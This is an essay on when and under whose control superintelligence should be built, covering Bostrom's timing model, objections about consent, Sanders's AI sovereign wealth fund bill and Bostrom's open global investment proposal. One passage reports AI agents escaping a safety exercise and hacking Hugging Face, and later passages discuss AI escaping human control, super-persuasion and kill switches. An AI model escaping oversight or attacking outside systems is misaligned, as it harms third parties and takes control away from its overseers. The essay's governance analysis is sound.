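Safety research might go much faster once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into the time until developers have AGI and a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year, then much more slowly. The first two stages roughly halve the risk in under sixteen months.

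This favors reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one example, AGI would normally arrive in five years and the risk starts at 20%. If developers could speed up as much as they liked, the best plan under the model would be to reach AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

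Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. He also assumes that people can keep an undeployed AGI under control while they study it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models two dangers during development, one from each increase in capability and one from having a dangerous system at all, and a pause stops only the first. A system can do damage before anyone releases it, as happened when OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face.

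In a more elaborate version, Bostrom lets developers run safety tests during the pause. They decide when to launch as results come in, launching early after repeated passes and waiting after failures. He adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, which a company with a competitor a few months behind may be unwilling to do.

Bostrom also worries that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Governments might exempt their armed forces, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He is most favorable to a pause in which the leading company uses its head start to work on safety, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

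### Who should want to wait

No single launch date is best for everyone, because people have different amounts to lose. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with *L* years left gains on average if (1 − *x*) × (*L* + 20) > *L*, or when the risk *x* is below 20/(*L* + 20). A person with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25%, and a person with 5 years left should accept up to 80%. At a risk of 30%, the launch would be a good bet only for the second person.

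The healthy twenty-year-old has 60 years ahead of her. With a one-in-ten risk of death and a 90% chance of 80 more years, she would have 72 years ahead of her on average, a gain of 12. She might still object because she is unwilling to gamble with the life she already has, or because she thinks nobody else was entitled to place the bet.

If success brought 1,400 years, the two people's limits would be about 96% and 99.6%, and their interests would hardly conflict. The conflict matters most if the benefits are modest.

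Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favor launching superintelligence earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. He rejects the opposing view, that a person who has had 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more, because old age is hard mostly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people want more time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

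All of these calculations assume that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in a hundred got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average after a successful launch would be 53.6 years. The highest acceptable risk would then fall from 97% to about 25%, and ninety-nine people in every hundred would be risking their lives without gaining any years. In this paper, Bostrom leaves out most questions about who shares in the gains, though he has a separate proposal about ownership.

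### Patients consent to surgery

A heart patient can refuse an operation, but superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including people who had said no and people who weren't ill. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he finds shockingly elitist. He thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

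Häggström also doubts that people would accept as much risk as the model justifies. He thinks most people wouldn't accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. He has no survey to show this, and neither does Decker, who guessed the opposite. But the paper needs more than a guess if it is to guide policy. Even if people are wrong to refuse the risk, that doesn't justify imposing it on them, just as a doctor may argue with a patient who refuses an operation but may not operate without his consent.

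The comparison with surgery has other weaknesses. Bostrom's patient has only months to live without the operation, whereas the average person has 40 years. Surgeons can usually estimate the risk from how many of their earlier patients died, but no one has launched a superintelligence before, so there is no similar record to use. A failed operation also leaves the patient's family alive, while a failed superintelligence could kill everyone.

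Defenders of the comparison can reply that people who refuse superintelligence also decide for others. If a majority votes to wait, a dying patient who would have taken the risk loses his only chance of survival. That is a serious loss, though the twenty-year-old can still answer that she is only asking not to be endangered, while he is asking to be rescued.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

The simple model also gives the same value to two very different launches. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of letting everyone live another 1,400 years. The second is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live another 1,400 years. Each gives the average person 42 years, compared with 40 if there is never a launch, so both rank above never launching. Bostrom confirms in a footnote that the risk figure can stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

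One commenter thought this undermined the whole approach. Hardly anyone would approve of the second launch, which kills 97% of humanity so that the rest can live longer. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing should think the first launch is worse, because it probably leaves nobody, while the second leaves survivors who could have children. If the second is monstrous, it is hard to see how the first could be acceptable.

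Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a risk that high was acceptable. He pointed out that his later models account for more. He also thought that deliberately killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress isn't, even if the same number of people died. And some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

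The reply about unequal outcomes is fair, since an all-or-nothing launch treats everyone alike. The reply about killing is weaker, because a company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue. The commenter's objection also applies to the more elaborate models, in which launching is still optimal at high levels of risk. With a starting risk of 50%, progress of 10% a year and some aversion to gambling, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 20.6%.

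### People who haven't been born

Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the person-affecting view was a poor basis for decisions about humanity's future. One argued that any earlier generation could have reasoned the same way and bet everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case people would probably have died out long ago.

Living people also care about what happens after they die, and in Bostrom's model they can reduce the risk to later generations by giving up a small part of their own life expectancy. In the earlier example, people wait 9.4 years and launch at an extinction risk of about 19%. If they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy, they could wait about 19.6 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. They would still expect to live for more than 800 years.

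On an impersonal view, which counts future people as much as present ones, delay looks better still. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction. If a surviving civilization would last a billion years, cutting that risk by one percentage point would add 10 million years on average, far more than a century's delay would take away. Häggström quotes a stronger claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That follows if at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future.

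Delay is also risky on the impersonal view, because something else might destroy civilization first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which people should keep waiting as long as another year's proportional gain in safety is larger than the yearly risk of such a catastrophe. If that background risk were 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 38 years, and the AI risk at launch would be just under 1%. With the same starting AI risk and rate of safety progress, the best wait in the person-affecting model was 9.4 years, with a 19% risk at launch.

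The tiny probabilities that made Häggström wary of counting future generations are a problem here too. If 10¹⁶ possible lives outweigh everything else, almost any sacrifice by people alive today becomes worthwhile. A sick person could reasonably ask why she should die to make it slightly more likely that someone else will ever exist. Most people probably give future generations some weight, but not that much, so their preferred launch date would fall between the best date for people alive today and the best date if future lives outweigh everything else.

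### Growth and longer lives

Superintelligence might also make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner who can use AI to speed up economic growth at a constant yearly risk of extinction, and who must decide how long to run it. A 1% yearly risk comes to about 33% over 40 years.

How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If a tenfold rise in income does little for someone who is already comfortable, there is little benefit to justify the danger, and the planner should stop early. But according to Bostrom's summary, the planner can tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces death rates. Extra years of life keep more of their value than extra goods do, since a rich person still has only one life in which to enjoy those goods. The case for taking a large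 risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on cheaper products.

### Living longer without superintelligence

People might be able to live much longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine could add the same 20 years, superintelligence would add nothing to lifespan, and the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's modest case would drop from 33% to zero. If ordinary medicine could add only 10 years, the limit would be 1 − 50/60, or about 17%.

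Bostrom agrees that this would change the result. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, because most people alive today would still be alive then. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main tables assume that it won't happen. Commenters found this omission strange in a paper that models the pace of safety research in such detail.

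Bostrom answered that progress on aging has been slow and that any treatment would take time to reach most of the world. He also expects new drugs to spend years in trials, even with help from AI. Those are reasons to think a breakthrough is unlikely soon, but treatments developed by superintelligence would also have to reach billions of people. If AI tools of the kind Aguirre favors could speed up medical research, people could have some of the benefits while they waited for superintelligence. Bostrom suggested that this hope was another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

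### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom ends the paper by denying that its analysis supports any particular policy. When posting it online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and wrote that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but might never finish it. He told commenters that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance was correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a single party in a parliament, and that it helps to work out each party's position separately. He also thinks voters and governments behave more as if only existing citizens mattered than as if every possible future person did.

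Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that a particular moral view implies it should. Bostrom does state his assumptions clearly, and philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't fully hold. But he also writes, without qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, and an executive looking for a reason to go faster could easily quote that sentence alone.

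*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers about total utilitarians at AI companies, makes a different charge. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, whoever or whatever experiences it. The essay argues that if AIs could be much happier and more numerous than people, total utilitarianism could recommend replacing humanity with them, or at least risking human extinction for their sake.

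Bostrom doesn't make that argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which gives no weight to the happiness of future AIs. The essay deals more with an earlier paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which describes a compromise that gives AIs 99.99% of resources and people the rest. The essay's evidence about the companies is weak. It relies on one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and on connections between senior staff and the effective altruism movement. It also concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. But its objection that a small group shouldn't gamble with everyone's future is about how the decision is made, so it applies just as well to a company that launches AGI because of a calculation about life expectancy.

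### The four cases

The 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk are about as many as occur from other causes every 68 minutes. Under Bostrom's model, both low-risk projects should therefore launch immediately. If superintelligence could stop most deaths, delaying the launch for a week to hold a vote would lead to more than a million preventable deaths.

A one-in-ten risk is below the 33% limit, so under the model, launching either high-risk project is also better than never launching. Whether it is better to wait first depends on how quickly safety research would reduce the risk. At a death rate of one in 40, waiting is worthwhile only if research would cut the risk by more than about 20% a year, while at the real death rate, about 6% a year is enough. The vote doesn't change these results because the formula has no term for agreement.

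Someone who counts future generations fully, and puts the risk of something else destroying civilization at 0.1% a year, would postpone both high-risk projects for as long as research could reduce their danger by even 1% a year. The same person would launch a project with a one-in-a-million risk, because civilization would be more likely to be destroyed by something else during the delay.

Häggström treats the support of most of the world's population as a minimum. Neither unauthorised project has it, and a lawful vote in one country wouldn't provide it either.

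## The case that public ownership would make it acceptable

Bostrom's calculations assume that everyone would share the benefits of superintelligence, and mostly leave aside who would own it. Many critics of the AI industry object mainly that a few private companies own a technology that draws on everyone's work and will affect everyone's life. If the public owned a large part of it, much of their objection would go away.

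Bernie Sanders, who later proposed a ban on superintelligence, made this case in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published in the New York Times in 2026. He assumes that AI will change the world and asks who will own and control the result.

There are three arguments for public ownership, and they don't all support the same policy. If AI draws on common knowledge, or puts everyone at risk, the public may be owed money. But if the trouble is that a few people have unchecked power over everyone else, the public needs a say in what the companies do, not just money.

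### Common knowledge

Companies train AI models on vast numbers of books, songs, news articles and conversations, often without asking or paying the people who produced them. Sanders argues that this knowledge is a public resource, so the public should share in the money made from it, as Norwegians and Alaskans do with their oil. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz developed the idea behind his plan. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that the public is entitled to be a co-owner because the models would be worthless without its data.

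The models would also be worthless without chips and electricity. A bakery can't run without flour, but that entitles the miller to the price of the flour, not to half the bakery. Bearer-Friend and Polcz could answer that the miller agreed to sell, whereas many writers never agreed to let their work be used. That strengthens the case for paying writers in particular. A novelist whose books were used to train a model without her permission has a better case for payment than a neighbor who never published anything, but Sanders would pay them the same.

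The comparison with oil has problems too. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. No government owned the world's books, and training a model doesn't use them up the way burning uses up oil. Nearly every fortune also depends on shared knowledge. A drug company, for example, relies on centuries of other people's chemistry. AI might still be a special case because it could replace the people whose work it learned from, but then the complaint is partly about the harm to them.

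If the argument succeeds, it applies to the whole world. Sanders writes in *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology* that the knowledge in AI comes from all over the world. His plan, however, would pay only Americans.

### Shared risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that the gains from superintelligence should be shared because everyone shares the danger. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If other people build a superintelligence, she shares the risk, so fairness entitles her to some of the benefits if it goes well. They suggest a general "Risk Compensation Principle", under which governments should consider having people compensated for risks that others impose on them, especially when nobody could compensate them after the harm. This resembles Nozick's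 option of paying everyone in advance, except that the girl gets her share only if the superintelligence succeeds.

They call their method a "vector field" approach, after the kind of map that shows wind direction with an arrow at every point. They ask in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should move people's views, whatever moral or political theory those people start from. A socialist and a libertarian disagree about how much governments should redistribute today, but both have reasons to want more sharing if superintelligence is coming. Nobody knows yet who will end up with the wealth, so an agreement to share it works like insurance. Generosity would also become cheap. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could give every person $40,000 a year.

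In a world that rich, even a very small share could transform poor people's lives. Bostrom and his co-authors think it matters most that the share isn't zero. Their argument therefore supports a guaranteed payment to everyone on Earth much better than it supports giving one country half of each company.

It also doesn't show that sharing the gains makes the risk acceptable. It treats safety as a separate aim, and a share of the profits is worth nothing to someone the AGI kills.

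### Unchecked power

Suppose one company runs the AI that a country's hospitals, banks and schools depend on. Its chief executive charges fair prices and has never cut anyone off, but nobody could stop him if he chose to, so a hospital director hesitates to criticize him in public. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of power domination. On his view, people who live under it are unfree even if the person who holds it is kind, which makes this a process reason.

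Bostrom and his co-authors argue for a similar conclusion by appealing to self-interest. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own. So before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence, most people have a reason to want power spread widely.

The argument supports a check on the chief executive, but that check needn't be public ownership. A law forbidding him to cut off hospitals might be enough, or a competitor that hospitals could easily switch to. Public ownership is a good answer only if it gives people a better check than these and doesn't give someone else the same unchecked power.

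### Sanders's bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would require every company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI to give half of its equity to a public fund. Gross receipts are income before costs, so a company could owe this tax while losing money. The bill covers advanced robotics, large data centers and the chips inside them, as well as models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the fund would take half of only those operations.

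Companies would pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the fund. The existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The same would apply to each class of shares, including those that give some founders extra votes, so a founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%, while the fund would have 50%.

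A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They couldn't own a stake in the companies, and they couldn't work for any of them in the five years after leaving the commission.

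Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. Spending 5% of that each year would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) is wrong, since the payment is yearly. But the bill only authorizes Congress to spend the money, on payments or on services such as health care, so Congress would have to decide each year whether to make any payments.

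It isn't clear where the cash would come from. Avi-Yonah notes that AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money (*Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, 2026). Under the bill, no payment may require a sale, which Axios interprets as a ban on selling (*Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz think such a large fund could sell shares regularly and keep its influence. But if it sold 5% of its holdings every year, a 50% stake would fall to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten.

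Sanders promises that the public can't lose money if AI companies crash, which is true in the sense that the public wouldn't have paid for the shares. But people might come to rely on the payments. Payments from Alaska's oil fund, which he offers as a model, fell from $3,284 per resident in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

The bill is with the Senate Finance Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Impose an excise tax on systemically important AI activity* (2026). Like the ban, it will lapse in January unless Sanders reintroduces it.

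### What half the votes could stop

Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down and to block decisions that would hurt people. In most companies, a motion fails on a tied vote, so with half the votes and half the board, the fund could block anything that needed approval, such as a merger, a new chief executive or the budget for an enormous data center.

A public fund with half the shares couldn't pass anything if all the private owners voted against it. To order a pause, dismiss a reckless chief executive or move money into safety research, it would need at least one of them to vote with it. And if the executives could start training a new model without asking the board, a tied board would leave them free to carry on. The fund would have more power in a company with many small shareholders, because some of them never vote, so half of all the shares could be a majority of the votes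 cast.

The bill also forbids the Commission to vote in ways that coordinate competition between companies. That is a sensible precaution against price-fixing, but it might also rule out a joint pause. Suppose the fund's directors at OpenAI and Anthropic would each delay a new model only if the other company did the same. The Commission could resolve this by arranging both delays at once, but the bill appears to prohibit that. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule, because all of the fund's directors would be pursuing the same goals. If the rule can't be enforced, the Commission might be able to slow the whole industry, but it would also have influence over every competitor's prices and products.

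A bigger gap is that an independent laboratory could build AGI before it had sold much of anything. It would then owe no shares, so the public would have no vote on whether to switch the AGI on.

### Income without control

Companies could share their profits without giving up votes. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), which Dafoe and Flynn also worked on, with Cullen O'Keefe and others, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. The promise costs a company almost nothing today, because it will probably never earn that much, so companies might be willing to sign. It could also benefit people in every country, including the girl in Azerbaijan. The main worry is whether anyone could make a company that rich and powerful keep its word.

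Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo is willing to pay a 10% tax on his company's AI use, according to Fortune (2026). If companies earned $200 billion a year from their models, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, or about $18 per American, which is much less than the $350 billion Sanders hopes for. To raise that much, they would have to earn nearly $12 trillion.

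If the payments were large enough, these schemes could satisfy people who think the public is owed a share for its knowledge or its exposure to risk. But they do nothing about unchecked power, since the chief executive who could cut off the hospitals would still be able to. Sanders made the same distinction in an interview carried by Newsday (2026), where he suggested that Sam Altman and President Trump might hope to "buy off the public" with 5% of profits. Altman and Trump have said they are working on a voluntary way for the public to own AI shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect those shares to come without voting rights, and warn that this administration or the next could cancel the deal.

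Avi-Yonah cares more about regulation than revenue and wants the government to hold a "golden share", a special share that carries control rights without requiring a large stake. The British government has held shares like this in privatized companies. A golden share could let the public stop a dangerous project even if it received no money from it, so it addresses the complaint about power better than the Windfall Clause does, but it doesn't compensate anyone for their knowledge or the risk.

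### Whether extinction is a distraction

Some critics think power is the only urgent problem and talk of extinction gets in the way of dealing with it. James O'Sullivan argued in the magazine Noema in December 2025 that fear of a future superintelligence draws attention away from the power AI companies already have. *AI and the falling sky* (2024), by Nancy Jecker and her co-authors, similarly warns that a focus on existential risk in academic ethics pushes other moral concerns aside.

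They have a point that such talk can help AI companies. A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is very powerful and that only careful experts like its own staff should handle it. People who lose their jobs or are put under surveillance may struggle to get attention when their concerns are weighed against the risk of everyone dying.

But a fear can be convenient for companies and still be justified. Tobacco companies would have welcomed the claim that air pollution was the real cause of lung disease, and air pollution does damage lungs. People can also worry about both who owns AI and whether it will escape human control. Sanders wrote in his New York Times essay that AI might come to act independently, with catastrophic results, and still spent most of the essay on ownership. If the chance of extinction is negligible, O'Sullivan and Jecker are right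 that present power deserves most of the attention. But if it is one in ten, protecting the powerless also means taking the risk of extinction seriously, because they would die along with everyone else.

### The same machine with a new owner

The most serious objection to public ownership is that it changes who profits from the machine without making it easier to control. If nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence from killing people, government ownership won't make it safe.

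Supporters can reply that an owner decides how much risk to take. Private investors want a return, while the Commission would have to promote public safety, and its directors could vote for caution even when it cost the company money. That would be an improvement if companies were knowingly neglecting safety. But safety is only one of five goals in the bill, alongside worker welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and the bill doesn't rank them. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* reserves one seat for an expert in AI safety, but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former head of product at an AI company could therefore fill the seat after two years away from the industry.

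Public ownership could even make people less cautious. If the fund doubled in value, the yearly payment could double too, and a politician who proposed a pause would be asking to cut every voter's check. DeHaven adds that the government already buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and can't do all this neutrally once it owns part of them. Norway is a mixed precedent. Its government owns most of the oil company Equinor and regulates it strictly, but the country has also kept drilling.

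Avi-Yonah points out that public ownership also creates pressure in the opposite direction, since voters may blame a government that owns AI companies for any harm the companies do. Private shareholders don't face elections. But elections may be a weak check, because voters would get their checks every year, while a catastrophe might come only once, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to vote the government out.

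### A government that owns the machine

Public ownership could also replace one unchecked power with another. A company can raise its prices or refuse to serve someone, but a government also has police and prisons. Bostrom and his co-authors warn that automated security and surveillance could let rulers stay in power without support from the public or the elite. They also imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Elections would no longer be much of a check on a government that controlled one.

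The bill contains some protection against this. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the Commission to the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates without taking orders from the president. The Commission would also have to publish its votes every quarter. But a party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress could control every list of candidates and fill four of the seven seats, a majority. American Action Forum fears that companies would then compete for political favor instead of customers.

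Private ownership doesn't stop governments from intervening in AI, though. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention a recent case in which the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline at short notice. They argue that a public stake with rules set by law would be more predictable than this kind of pressure, even for the companies. They may be right, but the fund would add to the government's existing powers without removing any.

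Libertarians also object to how the fund would get its shares. Reason calls the plan an outright seizure of property. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that taxes don't have to be paid in cash, and cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Even if a court accepted the comparison to the oyster tax, some ordinary people would lose money. Axios notes that pension funds own shares in these companies, so a retiree with $40,000 in such shares could lose about half of that in return for roughly $1,000 a year.

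### The fund and the ban

Three months after introducing the fund bill, Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. He asked whether people really wanted a machine that could act independently of human control, and answered, "I don't think we do" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

The two bills don't contradict each other. The public could own half of the companies that make permitted AI, such as tools for medical research, while the law banned anyone from building a superintelligence. In June, Sanders already wanted both public ownership and a nationwide halt to new AI data centers, as Common Dreams reported. He has continued to defend the fund since proposing the ban.

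The bills conflict financially. The $7 trillion estimate relies on current valuations, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that these depend on investors expecting more breakthroughs. If the ban halved valuations, the yearly payment would fall to about $500. During the pause on advanced AI, the fund would also own half of several companies that couldn't train or release new models.

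The ban also changes what we can conclude about Sanders's views. In June he presented votes and board seats as a way for the public to control a dangerous technology. In September he proposed to outlaw superintelligence for everyone, including a company half owned by the public, and his definition of superintelligence covers machines that only match people. So the leading advocate of public ownership in Congress doesn't think it would make AGI acceptable, though he thinks it would make less capable AI fairer.

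### The four cases

The owner is the same in all four test cases, so suppose that a public fund owns half of each project.

Once the public has its share, the argument from common knowledge gives no further reason to object to any of the projects, because a claim to be paid for one's work doesn't depend on how dangerous the product is or on whether anyone voted for it.

The argument from shared risk is stronger for low-risk projects than for high-risk ones. If a life is valued at $10 million, each person is owed $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death. Sanders's $350 billion a year would cover that even if the fund divided it among all eight billion people, who would each get about $44 a year. For a one-in-ten risk, each person is owed $1 million, which an American receiving $1,000 a year would take a thousand years to collect. Under the bill as written, the girl in Azerbaijan would get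 nothing in either case.

People who object to unchecked power will reject both unauthorised projects, even the safer one, if the developers can put everyone at risk without answering to the public. A public stake helps only if the fund's directors can vote on the project and are willing to block it. People with this objection can accept the authorised, low-risk project much more easily, provided that citizens can still change their minds later. If the authorised project carried a one-in-ten risk, the people who voted yes would have power over whether those who voted no lived or died, and the losing side could never reverse the decision if the machine killed them.

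## The case that the right form of control would make it acceptable

A public fund with half the votes could block a decision at an AI company, but others would still run it day to day. Some people therefore care less about who owns AGI than about who directs its development and who can make them stop. The main candidates for that control are a company with investors worldwide, a group of governments, a single government, and a company whose charter limits what its owners can do.

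A form of control could make building AGI more acceptable by lowering the risk, for instance by letting developers pause when a system looks dangerous. It could also make the decision to build it fairer by giving more of the people at risk a say.

### A company the whole world can invest in

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies should build AGI, with people and governments everywhere free to buy shares. His model has five elements:

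1. The companies encourage people in many countries to invest.
2. Companies and governments make it harder for any state to seize the business or its investors' shares.
3. The companies govern themselves more strictly than usual, for example with boards that meet more often and have more resources for oversight.
4. A government sets rules for responsible development, and may become a partner in the project.
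5. Countries add international agreements, as far as these are useful and achievable.

Bostrom thinks the industry already roughly fits this description, since anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. His proposal is therefore partly an argument against changes such as nationalization.

In his fullest example, a single American "AGI Corp" sells three classes of shares, with one, ten and a thousand votes each. Anyone in the world could buy the first class. The other two might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, with the thousand-vote shares going to founders and other key parties. No single country could hold more than, say, 20% of the company. The US government could stop AGI Corp from releasing a product, or halt development until safety standards were met. In return, the government would promise not to nationalize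 the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell.

Bostrom wants to rely on property law because courts and investors have used it for a long time, and it may hold up better under pressure than an organization created for the purpose. The pressure could be extreme, since any government would be tempted to seize a company that was about to become more powerful than most countries. But if senators, pension funds and foreign allies owned shares, they would all have a reason to object. Multinational companies do something similar when they bring in prominent local families as co-investors in countries with unreliable courts.

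AGI Corp could also keep some of its data centers abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. Bostrom also suggests a shared kill switch. Each participating country would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the American data centers, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to shut them down. The switch is meant to protect investors, though the same countries could presumably use it to stop a dangerous training run.

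Worldwide shareholding is also supposed to reduce rivalry between countries. A Chinese state fund that owned part of AGI Corp would profit if the company succeeded, so China would have a little less reason to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom concedes that the stakes foreigners can buy today are far too small to make rival countries give up their own projects. The United States might also refuse to sell its best systems abroad, and dividends would not make up for that if those systems decided wars.

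### Votes for sale

An obvious objection is that wealthier shareholders get more votes. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks how much they would have under the realistic alternatives. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. His rough estimate for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. If only Americans owned and controlled AGI, each with an equal stake, the figure would be about 0.96, because 4.2% of the world's people would have everything.

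However, a Gini coefficient doesn't distinguish between leaving people out and giving a few people a great deal. In the American project, each citizen's stake would be about 24 times the world average. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, so if they bought shares in Bostrom's model in proportion to their wealth, their stakes would average nearly 50 times the world average. His model leaves fewer people with nothing but gives those at the top more. Someone who worries mainly about oligarchs could reasonably prefer the American project.

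The share classes make a bigger difference. Suppose 99% of AGI Corp's shares carried one vote each and the other 1% carried a thousand each. The owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, and would like both profits and votes to be widely distributed. But his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 covers only share ownership, and control of a company with founder shares could be far more unequal.

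Under open global investment, the girl in Azerbaijan who shares the risk would own shares only if somebody bought them for her. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest and let them vote on how to use the shares. He also expects taxes on profits to pay for public services. Either would help her, but the model doesn't require anyone to buy her shares, and most of the tax would go to the country where the company was based.

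Another objection concerns who would get rich. In the forum discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Wei Dai, an early writer on AI risk, finds it hard to accept a plan that gives extra influence over the future to founders and early investors who, in his view, made extinction more likely. He recalls declining to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because he didn't want to add to the danger. By the time he wrote, the company was planning to raise money at $170 billion. Bostrom replies that the founders and investors acted under the existing rules, and that governments could still add, for example, an extra 10% tax on gains above a trillion dollars. Such a tax answers the complaint about money better than the one about influence, because a founder who could pay it in cash would keep his thousand-vote shares.

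### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom argues for his model mostly by criticizing three others. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the model for an American government project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned about it only after President Roosevelt died. Bostrom worries that a secret AGI project would put even more power in the hands of a few officials. Under his model, the company and the host government would both have to agree before anything went ahead, whereas a government laboratory would need only the government's agreement. His model would also need much less public money, and today's AI companies would have less reason to fight it.

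CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model for an AGI project run jointly by many countries. Bostrom grants that such a project would be fairer than an American one and that other great powers might prefer it, but his main worry is theft. Physicists at CERN have little reason to keep their discoveries from other countries, but a spy who copied the files of a trained AI system would have the system itself. The files would be very hard to protect with staff from all over the world.

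Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network, comes closest to what Bostrom wants. Its member countries invested money, earned a return and voted roughly in proportion to their contributions. But Bostrom also wants private investors, because wealthy and influential people will defend a project they partly own. He admits that an agreement between governments might seem more legitimate than a corporation, and that other countries might prefer an arrangement in which their profits didn't go through the American tax system.

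All three models would take time to set up, while companies and stock exchanges already exist. If AGI is two years away, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate would come too late. Short timelines are also a problem for Bostrom's own model, because regulators may be too slow to keep up with the company they are supposed to check. He compares the situation to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field have to use their own judgment, and suggests placing officials inside the company or creating a board to monitor it continuously. But the more closely the officials and the company work together, the less their two vetoes serve as separate checks.

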